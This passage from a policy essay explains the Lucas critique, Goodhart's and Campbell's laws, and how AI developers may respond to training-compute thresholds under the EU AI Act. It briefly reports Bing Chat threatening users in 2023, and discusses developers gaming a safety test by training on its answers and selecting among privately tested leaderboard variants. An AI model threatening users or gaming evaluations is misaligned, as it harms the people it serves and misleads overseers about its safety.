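For example, many modern models assume that a fixed share of firms change their prices each quarter. That may be accurate for a country where prices rise by 2% a year. If inflation rose to 30%, firms that kept their old prices would lose a lot of money, and most would probably change prices more often. The share depends on firms' decisions, which change with policy, so it isn't a structural parameter even though it looks like one when inflation is stable.

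Glasner (2015), in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*, makes a broader objection. The models Lucas favoured assume that everyone's plans are optimal and fit together. If an economist estimates the parameters when plans do not fit together, the estimates will differ from the values the model is supposed to have, and they may change when conditions do. Glasner suggests giving a range of forecasts to show how the result depends on plausible changes in the parameters, though he admits that this is messy.

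Models of expectations can still be useful, but an economist cannot call a parameter structural just because she derived it from a theory of rational choice. Lucas and Sargent themselves wrote in 1981 that whether a model is structural is "an empirical, not theoretical," question.

### Changes too small to alter beliefs

Central banks often want to know what would happen if they raised interest rates a little more than usual. Leeper and Zha (2003) asked when an ordinary model fitted to past data can answer this. In their theory, the bank sometimes switches between policy regimes, and people try to work out which regime they are in. If a change in interest rates is *modest*, meaning that it doesn't noticeably change people's beliefs about the regime, the model remains reliable.

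A change is modest if it is not unusual by past standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interest rates typically depart from the bank's normal rule by 0.25 points in a quarter. One surprise of that size would not make anyone suspect a new rule. Four in a row, all upwards, would add up to a full point. Four unrelated surprises usually add up to only about half a point, because some go up and others go down. In general, for k surprises of size s in the same direction, where a typical surprise is σ, the ratio of the total to a typical total is

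√k × s/σ

For four surprises of typical size, this ratio is 2. Statisticians often treat a ratio above 2 as unlikely to be chance, and people watching the bank closely might begin to think its rule had changed. A forecaster could then be wrong about the four steps together, even if they were right about each small step separately.

Harrison (2014) applies the same idea to a central bank's announcements about future interest rates. He argues that forecasts of the announcements' effects are reliable only if the announcements are unlikely to change people's beliefs about how the bank will conduct policy. He applies this warning to models with rational expectations too, because they usually assume that only one policy regime exists.

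The method needs a history of similar changes, so that the forecaster can tell what people will regard as normal. A first law on training compute has no such history. It also publicly establishes a new regime, so the forecaster cannot assume that developers will regard it as a continuation of existing policy, even if its requirements are light.

### Using past responses to policy news

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, showed that data from one policy rule can sometimes predict the effects of another, even if the change is large enough for people to notice. This requires knowing how people responded to news about future policy as well as to immediate changes.

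Suppose she has measured two responses under the old rule (the figures here are invented). A surprise rise of one point in this year's interest rate lowers output by 0.4% this year and 0.2% next year. News that next year's rate will be one point higher lowers output by 0.3% this year, because people cut their spending in advance, and by 0.5% next year.

Now suppose that the bank has always left interest rates alone after an oil shock, and that such a shock lowers output by 2% this year and 1% next year. The bank is considering a new rule, under which it would cut rates by one point in the first year and keep them half a point lower in the second. The forecast under the new rule is:

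- this year: −2 + 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.3) = −1.45%;
- next year: −1 + 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.5) = −0.55%.

People who know the rule expect the lower rate in the second year, so it already helps in the first. If the economist had treated each year's lower rate as a surprise, she would have left out this effect and forecast a fall of 1.6% for the first year.

The method depends on three assumptions. First, responses must be proportional, so that halving a change in interest rates halves its effect. Second, people must care only about the interest rates they expect and not about the rule behind them. Lucas's Phillips curve example violates this second assumption, because sellers respond less to a price rise if policy has made inflation more erratic. Third, the economist needs measurements of the response to news about every future period that matters, but she will usually have only a few and must approximate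 the rest.

Compute thresholds fit these assumptions badly. Duties start abruptly at the threshold, so developers' responses are unlikely to be proportional, and there have been few past announcements to measure them from.

### When to trust old behaviour

A forecaster can rely more on past behaviour if the policy change is small compared with changes that people have already experienced. But even a small change in a law can matter a lot to people near its threshold. A developer that plans to train a model with 1.05 × 10^25 operations can get under the EU's threshold of 10^25 by cutting about 5%, while one that plans to use five times as many would have to cut about 80%. The rule might therefore change only the first developer's plans. Economists call such a threshold a *notch*, because a small change in a choice there causes a jump in costs or duties.

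People also cannot respond to a change they don't know about. This rarely helps much with legislation, which is public, but it can matter when an agency quietly becomes stricter about granting licences. Applicants' past behaviour will then be a good guide until they notice. After that, it may be a worse guide than if the agency had announced the change, because applicants will wonder what else the agency might do without telling them.

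People often don't find it worth changing their habits for a policy they think is temporary. In Lucas's example of a temporary tax surcharge, households keep their spending habits, but the past relation between taxes and spending no longer holds. So the forecaster still has to decide which part of the old behaviour will continue.

Lucas's temporary tax credit is a clear exception. Firms can move purchases from one year to another, so they hurry to buy machines when they expect the credit to end. A forecaster should therefore ask whether people can gain from a temporary policy by acting earlier or later. If they can, expecting the policy to be brief may increase their response several times over.

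High switching costs also keep people doing what they did before, but they can make the eventual response sudden. Suppose a company could avoid a duty of $10 million a year by moving some of its work abroad, at a cost of $40 million. Ignoring interest, it will keep the work at home if it expects the duty to last three years and move it if it expects ten. A forecaster who has seen only short-lived duties will have seen no companies move work abroad, and may wrongly conclude that none would do so under a permanent duty.

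Old behaviour is usually a better guide to the next few months than to the next ten years, because people need time to learn about a policy, renegotiate contracts and build new equipment. But they can start adjusting as soon as they expect the policy. If buyers hear that a government may ban sales of a chip next spring, they may buy a year's supply in the autumn. A forecast based on their past purchases would then miss the largest change, which would come in the first few months after the news.

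## Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writers on policy often mention the Lucas critique together with Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. The three are easy to confuse, because each is a warning that something may stop working once a government relies on it. The Lucas critique is about forecasts based on past behaviour, Goodhart's law is about statistical relations that governments try to exploit, and Campbell's law is about the statistics themselves.

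### Goodhart on monetary targets

In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, depending on which deposits count, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had followed national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

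At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Five years earlier, he and a co-author had found a fairly stable relation between money, output and prices, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). He meant the remark as a joke. He says that, unlike the Lucas critique, it came from a few observations and not from any deeper analysis.

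Such a relation could fail if a central bank limits the growth of ordinary bank deposits and people move money into accounts that the official measure leaves out. Spending would then keep growing while the measure stayed on target. Some of the breakdown could also have come from how central banks chose their targets. If several relations are equally reliable, the one that looks best in past data has probably been lucky, and it will probably look worse later even if nobody uses it to set policy.

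The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this sentence in 1997, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about the auditing of British universities, though people often credit it to Goodhart. Her version is broader than his because it applies to any measure that becomes a target, while his was about a relation between two quantities that a government has observed and wants to exploit.

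### Campbell on social indicators

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in the 1970s about the statistics that governments use to judge programmes and people. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that Campbell's claim arguably came before Goodhart's. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

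One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Some American departments came under pressure to raise it, and officers could do so by not recording complaints. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. This practice made the clearance rate less accurate and the sentences less just.

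Campbell also compared voting figures with census figures in Chicago. Officials guarded the vote count carefully and the census hardly at all, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought this trust was justified, because jobs and power depended on the vote, while very little had depended on the census until recently. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

### One rule and three ways to fail

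A hypothetical rule can show how the three ideas differ. Suppose a government requires every AI model to score at least 80 out of 100 on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests. If a model scores lower, its developer must give it a standard course of extra training until it passes.

The government chose this test because models with high scores had caused few accidents. But suppose they had caused few accidents because their developers also watched for misuse after release. The extra training now raises the scores of other developers' models, but those developers still do not watch for misuse, so their models go on causing accidents. This is a case of Goodhart's law alone, because nobody has cheated and everyone behaves as before apart from obeying the rule.

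Now suppose that a high score does prevent accidents, and still does under the rule. An analyst forecasts that developers will release 40 models next year, as they did last year. But each release now involves a delay, so they release ten large models instead. The test still works, but the forecast is wrong for the reason Lucas gave.

Finally, suppose the test is new, so nobody has data on how its scores relate to accidents or has made a forecast from past behaviour. A developer obtains the questions and trains its model on the answers, and its safety staff stop looking for dangers the test doesn't cover. The score no longer measures anything useful, and the company's safety work has got worse. This fits Campbell's law, but no earlier relation has collapsed and no old forecast has failed. Strathern's sentence also covers this case, which helps explain why people now use Goodhart's name for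 almost any misuse of a measure.

Most real policies mix the three. Training compute, for example, becomes a target as soon as a law attaches duties to it. Corrupted measures also make it harder to check a forecast of a policy's effects. In the last case above, test scores would rise after the rule, and an evaluator who looked only at the scores would conclude that the rule had made models safer.

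### Four ways a measure can come apart from a goal

Manheim and Garrabrant consider a regulator who wants to achieve a goal, G, but can only observe a measure, M. They distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law by the cause of the failure.

The *regressional* variant comes from noise. Suppose M equals G plus a random error. If the regulator picks the cases with the highest M, some of them will have scored high because of luck rather than G. The regulator can correct for this by estimating how much of a high score is due to G. Sellers in Lucas's model of the Phillips curve make the same calculation when they estimate how much of a price rise is due to their own market. If G and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a model that scores 20 points above average on a safety test can be expected to be only 10 points safer than average.

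In the *extremal* variant, the regulator pushes M beyond the range anyone had studied. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of height and wind speed. The relation between them changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone who learned it near the ground would be wrong about the air higher up.

The *causal* variant occurs when the regulator's action changes the relation. If an energy planner builds many windmills where the wind is strong, the windmills slow the wind, and the earlier measurements no longer apply. The AI safety test in the Goodhart case above is another example, because the government raised the score without changing what had kept accidents low.

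In the *adversarial* variant, other people with their own goals cause the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the "cobra effect." The cobra effect gets its name from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Only the adversarial variant requires anyone other than the regulator to react. A measure can therefore fail even if a forecaster's fixed-behaviour assumption is correct. People can also change their behaviour without manipulating any measure, as Lucas's household does when it spends more because it knows a government payment will continue. Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match what the laws' originators discussed.

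### Predictions that change what they predict

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues formalised a related problem, which they called *performative prediction*. Statisticians usually assume that their data come from a distribution that stays the same whatever model they fit. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use and is written D(θ), where θ now stands for the predictive model's parameters, not for behaviour as in Lucas's equations. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from using it.

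Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 60 unsafe AI models a year when nobody inspects them. An agency forecasts next year's number and hires inspectors in proportion to its forecast. For every two unsafe models it predicts, the inspectors prevent one. If the forecast is θ, the actual number, ignoring random variation, is

60 − 0.5 × θ

The agency predicts 60 unsafe models, using data from the years without inspectors. It hires inspectors to match, and developers release only 30. The next year it predicts 30, hires fewer inspectors, and developers release 45. If it keeps using each year's result as its next forecast, it will predict 45, then 37.5, then 41.25, with the forecasts getting closer to 40. A forecast of 40 is performatively stable because it leads to 40 unsafe models.

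The forecasts converge here because each error is half as large as the one before. If the inspectors prevented more than one unsafe model for each unsafe model in the forecast, the errors would grow every year.

A stable forecast is accurate, but it may lead to a worse result. The mistaken forecast of 60 led to 30 unsafe models, and the accurate one leads to 40. If the agency cares more about safety than accuracy, it should not base the number of inspectors it hires on the forecast.

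The agency could find the stable forecast by trial and error because it made a new forecast every year. A legislator deciding on a single law usually can't do this. An analyst could calculate the stable forecast of 40 in advance, but only if she knew how many unsafe models the inspectors would prevent.

### Cheating by teachers in Chicago

Schools provide unusually good evidence for Campbell's law because researchers can look for cheating in the test answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) examined Chicago pupils' answers to each question on a standardized test for signs that teachers or administrators had changed answer sheets or given pupils the answers. The data covered grades 3 to 8 from 1993 to 2000.

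They looked for two signs. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, since pupils do not learn anything from having their answers changed. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores about 1.71, while a class in the middle both years scores 0.5. The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a group of weak pupils all giving the same correct answers to the hardest questions. In honest classes the two signs are largely unrelated, so finding both is much stronger evidence than finding either alone.

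Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary of their earlier working papers, gives 3–5%. The Chicago schools let Jacob and Levitt retest some classes under conditions that prevented cheating. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected of cheating, while the other retested classes kept their gains.

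New leaders took over the school system in 1996 and attached much more importance to the test, particularly for low-achieving pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. A forecast that assumed the earlier rate of cheating would continue would have been about right for most classrooms but far too low for the low-achieving ones, which had the most at stake.

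Under Campbell's law, a measure can be corrupted to different degrees, and these results do not show that the scores became worthless. Most classes showed no sign of serious cheating, although the method would miss subtler kinds, such as giving pupils extra time. Jacob and Levitt also cite studies in which schools neglected untested subjects or placed more pupils in special education. These changes fit the other half of Campbell's law, in which the measure harms the process it is supposed to monitor.

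### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

AI developers have a similar reason to raise their scores. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers use these votes to score each model, and journalists and AI companies pay close attention to the results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that a few large companies had privately tested many variants of their models and could choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its release of Llama 4. Some of the researchers disclosed a stake in the matter, having submitted models to the ranking for Cohere, a smaller AI company.

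Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants raises the score even if all of them are equally good. With 27 equally good variants and independent errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Arena, the ranking's operator, mentions a score with a margin of ±27 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points, and the highest of 27 such scores would on average be about 28 points too high. The error shrinks with more votes.

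Arena estimated the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. It rejected a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed.

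Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. This is a sensible way to correct for luck, but it doesn't help if a variant won because it suited the tastes of Arena's voters, since new voters will probably like it for the same reason. Arena considers any large gain a real improvement in the model, whereas Singh and colleagues worry that developers are learning to please Arena's voters without making their models better in general.

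Their evidence is an experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions, with an AI model judging the answers, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That is a fair objection to using the figure to estimate gains in the ranking, but the experiment still shows that a developer can train for the kind of question Arena's users ask. Large companies have more data for doing so. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data.

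If a law based duties on a test score, developers would have the same reason to try many variants and submit the best one. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once. A regulator could impose similar conditions, but it would have to know about tests that developers run on their own computers.

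## Finding the fixed-behaviour assumptions in an AI policy forecast

Forecasters rarely list the behaviour they take for granted. Kumar and Manning's count of large AI models looks like a projection about computers, but its growth rates and percentages summarise what investors and developers decided in the past. A reader can usually find such decisions by asking six questions:

1. What quantity does the forecast predict?
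2. Which relation in past data produces the prediction?
3. Whose decisions lie behind that relation?
4. What does the policy change in those people's costs, options or expectations?
5. How cheap is their best alternative, and how fast can they adopt it?
6. How large a response would reverse the conclusion?

The last question can save a lot of work. If a conclusion survives any plausible response, nobody needs to model the response in detail.

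### The audit applied to a count of models

Kumar and Manning forecast, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The count is cumulative and worldwide, so it includes old models and models that nobody offers in Europe. Fewer models will have duties under the EU's AI Act, whose duties apply only to models on the EU market. The forecast also isn't comparable with the figure of 5 to 15 providers, because it counts models, not companies. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, say in *AI Act Documents* that they used that figure as a working assumption.

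The method groups models into bands by size. In simplified form, the number of new models in a band is

total computing power × share used for training × band's share of training ÷ size of a typical model in the band

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's AI computing power can perform 10^28 operations in a year and that 40% of it is used for training. If 10% of that training compute goes to models that each take about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, developers will train ten such models that year.

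From 2017 to 2023, models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much computing power in total, but each one also needed ten times as much to train. Developers should therefore release about as many models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as with 10^26 to 10^27, once the largest models are big enough to fill the higher range. This helps explain why Kumar and Manning expect the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest one to stay at 14 to 16 a year, and the number above any fixed threshold to grow faster every year.

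Each part of the formula depends on decisions by different people. Investors, cloud companies and chip makers determine the total computing power. Developers decide how much of it to use for training, and whether to train one very large model or several smaller ones.

The EU's threshold affects some of these decisions more than others. It probably has little effect on total computing power, because it doesn't make chips more expensive. It has more effect on the share used for training because, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing compute thresholds attaches duties to inference, the computing that a trained model does to answer requests. It can affect the bands' shares most, since a model's size determines whether its developer is presumed to have the heavier duties. Developers also had a reason to release models before the duties began in August 2025, because models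 already on the market by then have a transition period, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

A developer's best alternative depends on how far above the threshold it planned to go. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to get advanced abilities from a model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computing power for inference. None requires a new data centre, so a developer could adopt them well within the forecast period. Their cost is harder to judge without evidence of what developers have done.

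It is still possible to estimate how much the forecast would change if developers shrank models to stay below the threshold. Kumar and Manning's median count rises by 88 during 2027 and 2028, to 165. Of the 33 models Epoch AI had identified above the threshold by mid-2025, six had compute estimates no more than 20% above it. That share is large because the biggest models at the time were not far above the threshold either. If the biggest models reach 10^27 FLOP and models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about 4% of those above 10^25 will be that close. If developers shrank all of these, the increase would fall by three or four models.

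To halve the increase, developers would have to shrink every new model between 10^25 and 10^26, in some cases by almost 90%. Alternatively, they could cancel or hold back the same number of other models. Either way, the count at the end of 2028 would be 121.

Whether the fixed-behaviour assumption matters depends on what the forecast is for. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. With the same staff, the number of models per person would rise from about two at the end of 2026 to more than four and a half two years later, or to more than three if developers responded by halving the increase in models. These figures overstate the work, since some old models will have left the market. Even with that large a response, a warning that the unit will have much more to do would still be correct,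 but a budget for exactly 165 evaluations would be wrong.

The European Commission's own behaviour could make a bigger difference. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still had not committed to a change by April 2026. In a copy of its guidance from May 2026, the Commission described the threshold as "currently under review." Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk would fall by more than half, even if no developer changed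 its plans.

Kumar and Manning concede that the rules could make their figures too high. That is plausible for the EU's threshold, but the American threshold of 10^26 operations could make their count of models above 10^25 too low. If a developer cancels a model of 2 × 10^26 operations to avoid the American duties and uses the same computing power to train two models of 0.9 × 10^26, the count above 10^26 falls by one, while the count above 10^25 rises by one.

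Epoch AI's list, the latest public count, has 33 models. That is close to the midpoint, about 34, between Kumar and Manning's figures of 24 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. But the match does not establish how good the forecast is, because the list stops at models from mid-2025, before the EU's duties applied, and its estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision" and labels ten "speculative."

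Later evidence suggests that the largest models have grown more slowly than Kumar and Manning expected. Their median forecast has two models above 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, but in September 2026 Epoch AI still gave the largest known training run as about 5 × 10^26. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it. If they have not, the compute thresholds probably don't explain the shortfall, because a developer that has already passed 10^26 avoids none of these duties by stopping short of 10^27. Slower growth in computing power is a more likely explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Kumar and Manning expected the total available to grow 4.1-fold. The first rate covers only new chips and the second covers all chips in use, so they could differ for a while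 without either being wrong. Even so, an evaluator who attributed the whole shortfall to the EU's rules would probably exaggerate their effect.

### Whose behaviour other forecasts hold fixed

Other forecasts hold the behaviour of different people fixed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing power and investment will probably keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists tight regulation, a change in investors' mood and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons growth might depart from that trend.

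A forecast like this is conditional on nobody slowing AI development, a condition readers can easily forget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some capability has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If a slowdown has a 40% chance, the overall probability is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. The condition is also related to the outcome, because governments are more likely to step in when progress is fast and alarming. If there is no slowdown, that may be partly because progress was disappointing.

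People also make less formal forecasts from measured leads and signed promises. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Analysts make similar measurements of how far one country's developers are behind another's. An analyst who concludes from such a measurement that export controls will preserve the gap assumes that the country behind won't find other chips or better methods.

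Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. These decisions show what the companies were willing to promise at the time. Using them to forecast how many signatories will keep their promises assumes that they will still want to when competition or the rules change.

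| Forecast | Whose behaviour it holds fixed | A response that could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | Developers | Training smaller models or releasing fewer |
| About 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (Epoch AI) | Developers and investors | Spending less on the largest models because of regulation |
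| Zero to 15 companies over the proposed American reporting limits (BIS) | Developers and owners of computing clusters | Staying just below the limits |
| 5 to 15 providers with the EU's heavier duties (the code's drafters) | The Commission | Leaving the threshold unchanged while more companies pass it |
| Export controls preserve a lead of a given length | Chip buyers and foreign governments | Stockpiling chips or developing substitutes |
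| Companies keep their voluntary safety commitments | Developers | Revising a commitment when rivals catch up |
| Growth in AI continues to 2030 (Epoch AI) | Governments and investors | Tight regulation or a loss of confidence |

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Forecasters can take decision rules from companies' published safety policies, which state in advance what a company will do, but companies can change these policies. Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

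This makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's next model will be ready before adequate safeguards are and, if that happens, a 20% chance that the company will have a significant lead (both figures are invented). The chance of a pause would have been 30% under the old pledge, but it is at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% under the new policy. If a law that slowed Anthropic's rivals raised the chance of a lead to 50%, the chance of a pause would rise to as much as 15%, even without any provision on pauses in the law.

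It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's actual decision rule changed. The company may once have been willing to pause regardless of what its rivals did and later become less willing. Or it may always have been unwilling to fall behind, in which case the new text describes its behaviour more accurately than the old text. Either way, a forecaster who treated the old pledge as fixed would have been wrong about what Anthropic would do when rivals were close.

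Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that in September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down and for an antitrust waiver to let companies coordinate on safety. His position is consistent with Anthropic being more willing to slow down if its rivals do too. A forecaster should therefore ask what each company expects the others to do, and whether the policy would change those expectations.

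### What changes little over a few years

The physical limits of existing chips are the clearest example of forecast inputs that hardly depend on what people decide after a law passes. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and assumes that developers achieve 20–60% of the peak in practice. At 40%, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a developer needs about 29,000 chips to train a model of 10^26 operations in that time. No law can change the chip's 16-bit peak speed, but a developer can switch to less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak and could halve the number of chips.

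Factories and power supplies also change slowly. A new chip factory takes years to plan, build and equip, so most of the chips that developers can buy in the next year or two will come from factories that already exist or are nearly finished. Large power connections take years too. Epoch AI found that the training runs in a draft of its projections would need more electricity by 2030 than was likely to be available, so it cut its median assumption for investment in the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

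Data centres under construction are fairly predictable because their owners have already spent much of the money and would lose it by stopping. Even in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which AI progress disappoints investors, companies finish the clusters they have begun. But owners can switch a data centre from training to inference in much less time than the years it took to build, so its completion date is a safer assumption than its use.

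The slow-moving inputs matter less than others for counting models. Epoch AI varied each of its six inputs in turn and found that hardware efficiency and the length of training runs made little difference, while the number of models and the way developers divide computing power among them mattered more. The slow-moving inputs are better for setting an upper limit, because a forecast that requires more chips than the factories can make is too high whatever developers decide.

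### The case against waiting for better evidence

This might suggest that governments should not regulate AI until they can predict how people will respond. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, makes a similar argument. It compares AI with early locomotives, which a British law of 1865 required to travel behind a person on foot carrying a red flag. According to AEI, people got used to slow vehicles and did not get out of the way quickly enough after the law was repealed. AEI gives no casualty figures, but the mechanism resembles the one Lucas described, in which habits formed under one rule fail under the next. The commentary concludes that governments should resist the rush to regulate AI and learn from experience first.

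Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting for evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. A government that demands proof of harm before requiring disclosure may therefore wait for documents that companies have decided not to write.

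Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering the largest models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They also defend using compute thresholds in these rules, although they agree that computing power can be a poor measure of risk. If a threshold is badly placed, some companies will fill in unnecessary forms, but Casper and colleagues consider that burden practically negligible.

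The Lucas critique supports part of this argument. A light rule that a legislature can revise produces some evidence of how developers respond, whereas a delay produces only more data from the old regime. Leaving AI unregulated is also a policy, and forecasting its results still requires predicting behaviour, such as how much companies will disclose voluntarily.

But the claim that a registration duty has almost no downside also assumes fixed behaviour. If developers think that registration will lead to stricter rules, they may train smaller models to avoid it, and the register will then miss some of the models the government most wants to know about. Casper and colleagues consider the worry about stricter rules and answer that a democracy should decide on the basis of the information, but they don't argue that developers will provide it willingly. One remedy is to start registration well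 below the size at which heavier duties begin, so that a model shrunk to escape those duties still appears in the register. The EU partly does this, because its lighter documentation duties apply to models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

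## How developers respond to training-compute thresholds

A developer can avoid the duties attached to a compute threshold by training a smaller model. How many developers will do this depends on what they would save, which depends on how the law treats models above and below the threshold and how it counts training compute.

### What the EU's threshold presumes

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, because it presumes that such a model is at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can contest the presumption about capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It can include evidence, such as actual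 or predicted test scores, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties for models with systemic risk apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission treats them as part of those duties.

The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that can change, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. As the largest models grow, a developer whose model is slightly above 10^25 FLOP should therefore find it easier to get an exemption. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so keeping a model slightly under it doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid designation.

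Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model just above the threshold has a 30% chance of an exemption and one just below has a 5% chance of designation. Crossing the threshold then raises the chance of having the duties from 5% to 70%. Ignoring the time the Commission takes to decide, this adds 65% of the full compliance cost to the developer's expected costs. A forecaster who assumed that the duties apply to every model above the threshold and none below it would overestimate the incentive to stay below by about half.

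### What counts as training compute

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run, and any further training by its developer counts toward the same compute total. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds another 2 × 10^24 after release has passed the threshold.

The rule is looser for other companies that modify the model. They take on duties of their own only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original model's compute. For an original of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that publishes its compute figure can therefore let others modify its model much more extensively before they take on duties. The European Commission thought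 that few modifications exceeded the limit in 2025 but expected more to do so later.

The guidelines also list what a developer must count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes separate rules meant to stop developers from lowering the total by reclassifying work. The two approaches agree on the main items but differ on several others.

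| Use of computing power | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and ordinary fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer discards | Counts | Counts |
| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs help train the new one | Does not count | Counts |
| Experiments whose results the developer discards | Does not count | Usually counts |
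| Testing a model for dangers | Does not count | Does not count |
| Fine-tuning a model only to refuse criminal requests | Counts | Does not count if the developer can justify the exemption |

Counting the compute used to train a teacher model can greatly increase a model's total. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of the teacher model. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a small model with help from a teacher that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The small model is below the EU's threshold under the Commission's guidelines, but its total would be 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP under the stricter rules, which count the teacher's compute. The teacher's developer would still have duties for the teacher if it offered that model in the EU.

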